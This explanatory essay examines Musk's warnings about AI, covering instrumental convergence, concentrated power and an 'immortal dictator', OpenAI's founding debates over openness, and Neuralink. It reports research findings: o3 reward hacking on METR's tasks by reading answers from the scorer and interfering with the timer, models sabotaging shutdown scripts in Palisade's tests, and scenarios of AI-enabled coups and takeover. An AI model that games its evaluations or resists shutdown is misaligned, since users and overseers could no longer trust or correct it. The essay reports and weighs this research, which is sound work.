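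Musk therefore relayed memorable examples without stating instrumental convergence, the general principle that connects them, although his strawberry story implies the part about resources. Emerj noted the similarity between Musk's spam example and Bostrom's paper-clip machine.

### Pinker on the will to dominate

In the Edge discussion, Pinker objected that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted by MIRI). He argued that some people want to dominate others because of how natural selection shaped human brains, and that engineers who build an intelligent machine don't need to copy that evolutionary history.

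Pinker's argument is a good one against Musk's image of AI as a demon, and against anyone who thinks that intelligence itself produces a lust for power. But it does not apply to the spam filter or the strawberry picker, which have no urge to dominate anyone. MIRI agreed with Pinker that a superhuman AI would not be a megalomaniac, but answered that power is useful for almost any goal. It quoted Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI "can use for something else".

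Pinker could answer that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money is useful for almost any human goal, yet most people don't rob banks, because they have other goals and the risk is too high. This comparison somewhat weakens predictions about modest systems with many competing aims, but it applies less to a superintelligence with one open-ended goal and little chance of being caught. Whether anyone will build such a system is an empirical question that the pi example doesn't settle.

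### Whether an intelligent system would understand what people meant

Others object that a truly intelligent system would know that its makers didn't want a planet of strawberries. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, which Salon summarised, saying that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that the plan served nobody's interests, including its own. He also thought the strawberry picker really described Silicon Valley companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors. He thought technologists found the story plausible because they were used to organisations that behave that way.

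The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a system may know what people value and still have no reason to act on it. He gave the example of Facebook, where employees know that users enjoy offline friendships but the company has little incentive to promote them. He also argued that the resemblance between companies and dangerous AI is no evidence against the danger. If anything, companies show that an organisation full of intelligent people can pursue a narrow goal and ignore the harm.

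Chiang had also suggested that a superintelligence might be something harmless, such as a mathematician that only proves obscure theorems. One Slate Star Codex reader replied that if he cared only about theorems and had enough power, he would turn other people's atoms into more of his own brain, which is the same argument as the pi example. Another reader pointed out that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous system in another.

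Alexander's distinction between knowing and caring is sound, but it shows only that a system might ignore its makers' intentions. Some of his readers complained that he had attacked Chiang's analogy without giving reasons to expect the danger. Developers now train language models to follow the intention behind an instruction, and a model asked to reduce spam will normally suggest a better filter, so Musk's literal-minded machine looks less like today's AI than it looked like the AI of 2014.

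Yet current systems do sometimes behave as Alexander described. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from METR, a Californian group that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 automatically scored programming and research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, o3 found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it and interfered with the timer. METR found this kind of cheating in about 30 per cent of 128 runs on one set of tasks, where the model could often see how the scoring worked, but in only 0.7 per cent of 1,087 runs on a broader set. METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. Answers given afterwards don't show what guided the model at the time, but they make it unlikely that the cheating came from ignorance of what the user wanted.

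### Recent evidence on self-preservation

A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research resembles the pi example on a small scale. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish describe giving AI models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The model had enough access to the computer to alter the shutdown script.

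In an early round, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7, while the Claude and Gemini models in that round obeyed the instruction every time. The team then ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and varied the wording. In the worst case, a model sabotaged the shutdown 97 per cent of the time.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused because they had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's trials also showed that how often models resisted depended heavily on the wording.

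Both explanations fit the basic idea of instrumental convergence, which requires only a task that a shutdown would interrupt, not a fear of death. But a machine that stops resisting when somebody states the priorities clearly is much less worrying than the one in the pi example, which would resist whatever anyone told it. The experiment also gave the models an easy way to interfere, and developers have since replaced most of those models.

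*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, tries to make the phrase "most goals" precise by proving results that a simple case can illustrate. Suppose a system can open one of two doors. One leads to a single final outcome and the other to a choice of three. If the system's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the best one lies behind the second door three times out of four. Shutdown resembles the first door because it leaves the system with no further choices, so a system with a randomly chosen goal would usually do better by avoiding it. Training doesn't choose goals at random, however, and developers can try to make acceptance of shutdown one of them.

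In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubted that the claim predicts much on its own, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He argued that the claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This describes the superintelligence in Musk's stories, but not the models that Palisade tested.

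## Concentrated power and the "immortal dictator"

If one superintelligence gained near-absolute power, either the machine or the people who built it would rule. Musk briefly raised both possibilities in Paine's April 2018 documentary, and reporters interpreted his remarks in different ways.

### The passage in the film

Live Science printed the longest English version. In it, Musk says that humanity is "rapidly headed toward digital superintelligence" and that if "one company or a small group of people" manages to build it, "they could take over the world". An evil human dictator will at least die some day, he says, but "for an AI there would be no death", so people would have an immortal dictator they could never escape.

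*„Ai încredere în acest computer?”*, a report in the Romanian magazine Revista Cariere, includes an opening clause that Live Science omits. In it, Musk calls a future with "democratised" AI the least frightening one he can think of, and gives the possible takeover as his reason. The report is a translation, so it is weak evidence of his exact words, but it suggests that he began with a warning about the owners of an AI.

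Musk first describes a company or small group taking over the world, but later in the passage the dictator who never dies is the AI. He doesn't explain how power passes from one to the other, though Paine may have cut the explanation.

Reporters filled the gap in different ways. Ducharme wrote that anyone who develops a superintelligence could become the immortal dictator, while Holley gave that role to the supercomputers. According to UK Tech News, the AI would outlast its human leaders and keep their oppressive regime going. The article is wrong that Musk was talking about authoritarian governments, but this interpretation is the only one that makes sense of the whole passage. Under it, people use the system to take over, and the system goes on enforcing their rule after they die.

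Musk's other remarks suggest that he feared both AI itself and the people who might control it. On 6 April, the day after the film's premiere, he posted a line from *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master", which Ducharme called an opaque comparison. The monster says this to the man who made him, so Musk was presumably thinking of a machine that rules its makers. But at the Recode conference in 2016 he had named "the people controlling the computer" as a danger, along with the computer itself.

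That September, he told Altman in an interview for the start-up investor Y Combinator that he didn't expect an AI to develop a will of its own straight away. He was more worried that somebody would use it badly, or steal it from people who meant well. In 2018, he told Rogan that the most likely danger was people using AI against each other. He seems to have expected people to misuse AI before AI itself took control.

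### What each danger assumes

The two dangers depend on opposite outcomes of the control problem, because people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and a superintelligence that obeys people can't rule them.

Together, the dangers of concentrated power and uncontrolled AI make Musk's warning stronger than either would alone. If one company builds a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else's, the company's managers will hold unchecked power, or the system itself will if they can't control it. Everyone else will have no remedy if the managers' intentions or the system's goals turn out to be bad. Musk didn't set the argument out like this, but it gives people who think the control problem is easy a reason to worry too.

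### From a technical lead to world power

The argument in the film, with its missing steps supplied, runs as follows.

1. One company or small group builds a superintelligence before anyone else does.
2. This lead gives the group, or its system, a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Whoever holds the advantage uses it to become the only real power in the world.
4. Sooner or later an AI exercises that power, in pursuit of its makers' goals or its own.
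5. The AI does not die, and its goals do not change.
6. Nobody can overthrow it, so its rule is permanent.

Musk's claim that the group "could take over the world" amounts to the premise of a decisive strategic advantage. He also said that the AI would not die and that people could never escape it. He did not explain how an AI would come to hold that power or why its goals would stay the same.

Whether a lead is decisive depends largely on the speed of takeoff. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is unlikely to be enough for world domination. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, and its system is about 67 million times as capable. Nobody has a unit for measuring capability this way, and the rival might steal the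 leader's work, but the example shows why people who expect a slow takeoff tend to doubt that one project could dominate.

A decisive advantage also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. It had few bombs at first, and a war of conquest would have needed the support of soldiers, voters and allies. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and argues that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back. A small group whose AI systems could do the work of an army might also have fewer reasons, because it would need to persuade far fewer people.

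### Death as a limit on tyranny

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. In extracts he posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world has been lucky.

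Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders still believes in it. While freer countries exist, future leaders have to learn from them or the regime falls behind, but what they see abroad may destroy their faith in their own system. Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries. Musk's immortal dictator would need no successor and would have no freer countries to compete with.

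Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). If the risk is the same in every century, that is about half a per cent per century. He admitted the estimate involved guesswork.

A dictator's death does not always end the dictatorship. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. Most dictators, however, lose power in some other way before old age can remove them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

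That finding, which seems to undermine Musk's point, comes from a world in which dictators can lose power in many other ways. Suppose a ruler has a 6 per cent chance each year of being overthrown and a 2 per cent chance of dying. On average he rules for about 12 years, and he would rule for about four years longer if he couldn't die. Suppose AI surveillance and AI soldiers then cut the chance of overthrow to 0.1 per cent a year. He would rule for about 48 years if he could die and for about 1,000 years if he couldn't. The percentages are invented, but they show that death matters most when nothing else limits a ruler. Musk's dictator is frightening mainly because nobody could overthrow it, and its immortality makes that much worse.

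### Whether software that can be copied would rule forever

Musk inferred that an AI "would live forever", apparently because it has no body to grow old. Software can outlast the machine it runs on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution could protect its records, including a detailed statement of its goals, by keeping several copies and using the majority version wherever they differ. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

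This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need to spread its copies around the world. Distance does not help against a design fault, because every copy has it. An attacker who found the fault could use it against all the copies at once.

The ease of copying that would make an AI ruler hard to destroy would also make it harder for one group to keep the only superintelligence. Until the group has secured its position, anyone who steals its system has an equally capable one, and the group loses its lead.

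Even a system that survives may not keep the same goals. An AI that governs has to learn about new events, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning may change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions against this.

- The institution could restart an original copy of the system for important decisions and tell it only what it needs to know.
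- It could give several copies the same facts in a different order and see whether they reach the same answer.
- Copies that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot.
- If all this failed, the institution could ban the ideas that caused trouble, or stop research in philosophy and technology altogether.

The last of these would be terrible but effective, because a government that stops all change on Earth never has to adapt.

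The three authors also examine why governments have fallen or changed in the past. The table adapts their list, with the Romanian example added.

| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | How an AI-run world government might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Germany's defeat in 1945 | No rival state remains |
| Ageing and death | China's reforms after Mao | AI systems continue to apply the founders' goals |
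| New technology and ideas | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The government is too far ahead for an invention to help its opponents, or it stops research |
| Rebellion | The Romanian army changed sides in 1989 | AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might desert |

An immortal ruler removes only one of these causes. To remove the others, the ruler must already dominate the world and have AI systems that reliably serve its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume much of this. Their main claim is that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, and they don't argue that this is likely to happen. They are fairly sure that a dominant institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure about giving AI systems the right goals and keeping them stable. The company Musk describes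 would have to defeat the powers whose consent they assume.

Others who take the idea seriously also have doubts. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) agrees that a regime could solve its succession problem by building its aims into an AI system, but thinks one power is unlikely to dominate the world. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he calls that part of his case "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. An "immortal" dictator is therefore best seen as a serious possibility, but running on a computer would not be enough to produce one, because several other things would also have to go wrong.

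### The emails about DeepMind and an "AGI dictatorship"

Musk had worried about concentrated power in private for more than two years before the film. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a paragraph he drafted in December 2015 for OpenAI's launch, promising that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". Altman had written to him in June of that year that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest, so the idea was not Musk's alone.

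His best-known private remark on the subject came in an exchange about salaries. On 21 February 2016, Brockman asked how much OpenAI should offer two researchers it wanted to hire. Musk replied early the next day that it should offer more, because OpenAI would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

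Like the passage in the film, the phrase is ambiguous, since the "one mind" could be an AI or Hassabis. The email is good evidence of Musk's fears, but it provides almost none about DeepMind's intentions. Musk cited nothing that Hassabis had said or done, and the archive contains no reply from DeepMind, whose founders had asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google.

In the archive, the phrase "AGI dictatorship" appears in an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017 and signed "Greg & Ilya". Sutskever was describing Musk's concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", which he and Brockman shared. Musk replied nine minutes later and did not dispute the description, so he probably did hold the view. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* wrongly attributes the words to Musk,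 and its headline gives the wrong year.

Sutskever wrote the sentence while arguing against Musk. The four men were discussing a company that would take over OpenAI's work. A week earlier, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, but that this would change quickly and his influence would fall to about a quarter as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep control once AGI was close, whatever his current intentions. They wrote that if the goal was to avoid a dictatorship, it made no sense to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk called the email "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

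The objection exposes a problem in Musk's argument, whoever was right about him. If a decisive lead is dangerous in anyone's hands, it is also dangerous in the hands of people who built the system to stop someone else from ruling the world. Their good intentions help only if they last and those people stay in control.

### What the classic argument had to say about despots

The people who made the classic argument in 2014 were mostly worried about AI that nobody could control. In its reply to the Edge discussion, MIRI said it feared systems that would take people's resources in pursuit of some unrelated goal, not AI despots. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether its owner is kind or cruel, because either would lose everything. Brockman made this point to Musk in a January 2018 email: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

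Bostrom had already written about human tyranny, however, listing a repressive totalitarian world regime among the possible disasters in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He also coined "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a tyrant or an AI. Musk's contribution was to make the AI's owners central to a public warning.

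This change makes the warning easier to defend. Pinker had objected that engineers had no need to give a machine an urge to dominate. That objection doesn't apply to people who rule through an AI, because some people already have the urge and the machine only has to obey. The danger also doesn't depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence, so a listener who found the strawberry picker absurd could still accept that a company shouldn't have unlimited power.

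But if the main danger is that the wrong company wins, the obvious response is to win first, and Musk drew roughly that conclusion in his email about DeepMind. A race leaves less time for work on control, so trying to prevent a human dictatorship could make an AI takeover more likely. In his January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

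### Research on AI-enabled seizures of power

Researchers have since described in more detail how a small group could use AI to gain political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate. Many coups fail because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems can do these jobs, the plotters no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials.

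The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him and not to the law. The people who build AI systems could give them loyalties that stay secret while governments and armies come to depend on the systems. Or a few people at a leading company could have sole use of systems that outperform human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

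None of these requires a "godlike" superintelligence or a ruler who never dies. The AI only has to match or exceed the best people at the skills that matter for seizing power. This makes the danger nearer than the one in Musk's film, but a coup in one country is not an existential risk unless the new rulers go on to dominate the world. The report also pays much more attention to governments than Musk did, who spoke of a company or a small group. A president who already commands an army might be closer to taking full control.

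The case still rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Plotters would have to get AI systems into armies and ministries without alarming everyone else, and other countries would have time to react if the change were slow.

A human coup could also lead to rule by an AI. Plotters have to trust the systems that seize power for them, and because they work in secret, they can't ask many people to check those systems. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have given it control of the army. On the other hand, an AI that took over a country and then handed it to its owner would be some evidence that the control problem was easier than Bostrom feared, though everyone else would still live under the owner's rule.

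In December 2025 Hadshar argued that power could also become concentrated gradually, through growing inequality and through AI damaging people's ability to understand what is happening. Musk's picture of a group taking over the world does not cover this case, in which there might be no coup to resist and no moment when most people realised they had lost their say.

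## Remedies other than regulation

Besides calling for regulation, Musk paid for research on AI safety in 2015, helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, and started Neuralink in 2016. These projects addressed different premises of the classic argument. The safety research was meant to solve the problems of specifying an AI's values and controlling it. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Musk hoped Neuralink's brain interface would make people part of the AI, so that there would be no separate machine to control.

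### The open letter and the $10 million

In January 2015 Musk took part in a conference in Puerto Rico organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. He also signed the institute's open letter on AI. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, and thousands of people added their names later.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for more research and states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, which made it easy for people with very different views to sign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Etzioni, who later criticized Musk. The letter is good evidence that leading researchers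 thought safety was worth studying, but not that they shared Musk's alarm.

Musk announced his gift of $10 million on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them. This was a better argument than the one in his Edge comment two months earlier, because anyone could read the list of signatories but not check what he had seen at DeepMind.

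Nearly 300 teams applied for the money. The institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The table lists some of the projects and the problems they address.

| Project | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Three projects on learning what people prefer by observing their behaviour | Value specification |
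| Benja Fallenstein (MIRI), on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values | Value specification and control |
| Tom Dietterich, on systems that detect when they cannot cope with a new situation | Features of the world that designers did not anticipate |
| Manuela Veloso, on systems that explain their decisions | Human supervision |
| Heather Roff, on human control of AI weapons | Military use, mostly of narrow AI |
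| Michael Webb, on the economic effects of AI | Jobs and incomes |
| A joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre | Long-term policy |

Only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for this round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly over three years, which made short projects hard to fund. The largest known grant went to the Oxford and Cambridge centre directed by Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had described the problem Musk was now paying the centre to work on. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, gives the grant as $1.5 million, about a fifth of the round, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives it as £1 million, roughly the same sum.

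The first round supported more than 40 papers, and the Future of Life Institute then spent more of Musk's gift on a second round focused on AGI safety. The papers' impact is hard to judge. Open Philanthropy warned at the time that the research might contribute nothing useful. It also noted that the first round included rather little work on deep learning, perhaps because the grants were small and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. That gap looks more serious now because every leading AI system is built on deep learning.

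When Tegmark announced the grants, he said the danger of the "Terminator" scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues (Kumar). Musk had used the same imagery on CNBC a year before.

### Why Musk wanted many AIs

The plan for OpenAI started from the assumption that nobody could stop AI. Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity could "almost definitely not" be kept from developing it (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

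Altman's proposal distributed control less widely than it sounds. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Musk and Altman, would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. In November Altman also suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. From the beginning, then, the founders meant to spread AI widely but keep the power to withhold some of it.

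In a draft of OpenAI's mission statement on 8 December, Musk wrote that the laboratory would spread AI as broadly as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills", and that AI should develop towards "the future desired by the sum of humanity". He did not explain how to combine conflicting wishes. When the founders announced the laboratory three days later, Fortune (2015) described them as wanting to put their thumbs on the scale in favour of humans.

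He kept to this view. In his April 2016 email, he wrote that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure that its power was "widely distributed". He told Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that democratising AI was the best available option, though somebody else might think of a better one. In Paine's 2018 film, he still thought it the least frightening prospect.

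Wide distribution would also give AI to people who want to do harm. In December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this quite a bit, and Altman answered that the good majority would restrain the bad minority, as it does now. Brockman drafted a similar answer for *Wired* in March 2016, and Musk approved it.

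1. Few people want to do harm on a large scale.
2. If everyone has AI of about equal capability, most of it belongs to people who don't.
3. Each system does what its owner wants.
4. Working together, the majority's systems can stop whatever the minority's systems attempt.
5. Nobody can therefore use AI to dominate or destroy everyone else.

If a million people have equal systems and one in a thousand uses his to attack the rest, there are 999 defenders for every attacker. With a single system, everyone depends on the character of its owner, and the people who compete hardest for that kind of power may not be typical. The argument is reasonable for ordinary software, but it assumes that no system pulls far ahead, that owners can control their systems, and that defence is about as easy as attack. The classic argument casts doubt on the first two assumptions.

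### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the greater danger, that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligence. If anyone could control it, even Dr. Evil, he thought that would be better than people had any right to expect.

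Alexander also described a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances.

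Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, but he expected neither. To support the idea of a fast takeoff, he argued that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cow-like intelligence to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The last stretch owed a great deal to accumulated knowledge rather than better brains, which weakens the comparison. However, his objection only requires a fast takeoff to be likely enough that the risk outweighs the benefits of openness.

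Alexander also questioned whether openness was needed to prevent a dictatorship. He argued that if AI made a company powerful slowly, the government would notice and could regulate it or break it up. If AI let a company defeat the army before the government could react, takeoff would be fast, and publishing the research would be dangerous. This leaves out the possibility that the government itself is the threat. Alexander also treated rule by Google as a minor evil compared with extinction, which is fair only if that rule would end some day, because a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe too.

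Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had petitioned for open-source AI, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted the public to oppose large, secret AI projects, and he thought the first human-level AI would depend on the scale of its computing resources. If it needs a vast data centre, a careless amateur can't do much with the plans, but a careless company or government could, and Dr. Good has most reason to fear those rivals.

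### The exchange of January 2016

Alexander's objection reached Musk within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the published email criticised Musk's recent interviews, writing that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might make the world less safe. The correspondent linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied with an accurate summary of the objection and no counter-argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps somebody unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was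 "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Musk's remarks on Tyson's radio show the previous March suggest that he expected a hard takeoff, though his assent alone does not show this. Someone who expects one, and agrees that openness would then help unscrupulous people, has little reason to think that many equal AIs will keep each other in check.

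Musk nevertheless continued to recommend publicly that AI be widely distributed. His position was consistent if he meant that everyone should be able to use AI, not that everyone should have the designs. Brockman drew this distinction in his draft for *Wired*, writing that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits" of its research.

This version avoids Alexander's objection but gives up the safeguard that distribution was supposed to provide. A laboratory that lets people use its AI but withholds the design can withdraw access, alter the system, or reserve a better version for itself, so other people can't use the AI to check the laboratory's power. OpenAI would then hold the concentrated power that Musk had co-founded it to prevent.

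### Bostrom's paper on openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the control problem from what he called the political problem of getting whoever holds powerful AI to use it for the common good. He agreed with Musk that openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI, but thought it would probably make the control problem worse by narrowing the gap between the leading projects.

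Suppose a team has a working superintelligence and needs six more months to finish its controls. A team two years ahead can wait, but a team with a rival one month behind would lose its lead by waiting. The same problem arises if the controls make the system run a hundred times slower. More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three competitors and 88 per cent with twenty.

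*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the same debate, applies this reasoning to Musk's own laboratory. It argues that DeepMind became more dangerous once it had a close competitor, and that OpenAI's publications helped create other competitors that might care less about safety.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would restrain each other for people's benefit. Competition among modern humans did nothing to save the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Systems built from the same published code might share a flaw and fail together. Even AIs that did balance each other might treat people as the great powers of seventeenth-century Europe treated small principalities, which survived by allying with a strong power. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers is more likely to contain one that uses it.

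Parts of the paper support OpenAI's approach. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was clearly good, and that outsiders might notice risks that a project's own staff were too optimistic to see. Rivals who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners on safety. He also thought that early openness would do little harm, because the information would spread anyway before it became dangerous. This supports Sutskever's plan to share now and close later. But Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory's present openness is not a binding promise if the laboratory is free to stop sharing.

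He called his conclusions tentative, and people who worried about AI disagreed with each other. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid that the power to create AGI would be concentrated in a few hands.

### Openness and the nuclear comparison

Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons counts against distributing AI. Slate Star Codex quoted his August 2014 post and concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". Musk's own remarks in 2018 are also hard to reconcile with each other. At SXSW he used the comparison to argue for tighter control of AI, but in the film released less than four weeks later he recommended democratising it.

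Musk could have appealed to deterrence, since no country has used nuclear weapons in war since a second country acquired them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz even argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. But Waltz was writing about states, which have territory to lose and which an enemy can identify, so the argument doesn't extend to every household.

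Alexander's version of the comparison is harder to answer. He imagined that in the 1920s a group of elites, afraid that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, discovered a kind that anybody could build from car parts. If the builder made a mistake, the bomb would blow up half the world. The elites sent instructions to every home, and within a week both hemispheres had been destroyed. Deterrence would not have helped, because the people who set off the bombs did so by accident.

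Unlike a bomb, AI can be used for defence as well as attack. For example, a program that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them, and wide access may well be the best policy for such systems. But these are mostly the narrow systems that Musk did not consider a threat to humanity.

### The brain interface

At the Recode conference in 2016, Musk said that if people created a superintelligence far beyond themselves, it was "very important that it be benign" (Leaf). But he said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats, and he didn't want to be a house cat. In this scenario, the machines look after people well, but people no longer decide anything important. The classic argument doesn't include this fear, because control has not failed in any obvious way. The fear is close to his worry about being a biological boot loader.

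Musk's answer was to connect the brain directly to computers. He explained the idea to Altman that September, and Inverse presented it as the other half of his plan, alongside OpenAI. Musk argued that people already have a digital self in their phones, computers and email, which makes them "effectively superhuman", but that they are limited by bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between brain and machine each second.

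People type information far more slowly than computers can transmit it. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about four characters a second. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character because much of it is predictable, so the typist transmits about four bits a second. A home internet connection can carry 100 million bits a second.

Musk then compared the arrangement he wanted to the way the limbic system, which he identified with instinct, works with the cortex, which does the thinking. He said the two generally work well together and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. With a fast enough link, AI would become another layer, and each person would be an "AI human symbiote". If everyone who wanted this could have it, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well", because people would collectively be the AI.

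Neuralink became publicly known in March 2017. It planned to start with medical devices and treated merging humans with AI as a distant goal. In September 2018 Musk told Rogan that merging was probably the best option, reasoning that people who can't beat AI should join it. He made the same case to Axios in November.

### Whether a faster link would give people control

Bostrom had already cast doubt on the bandwidth argument in *Superintelligence*. He noted that the human eye can send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and that the hard part is making sense of them. A faster connection would not make anyone think faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act and make choices at only about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. They predicted that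 Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate too, and suggested that he could just use a telephone instead.

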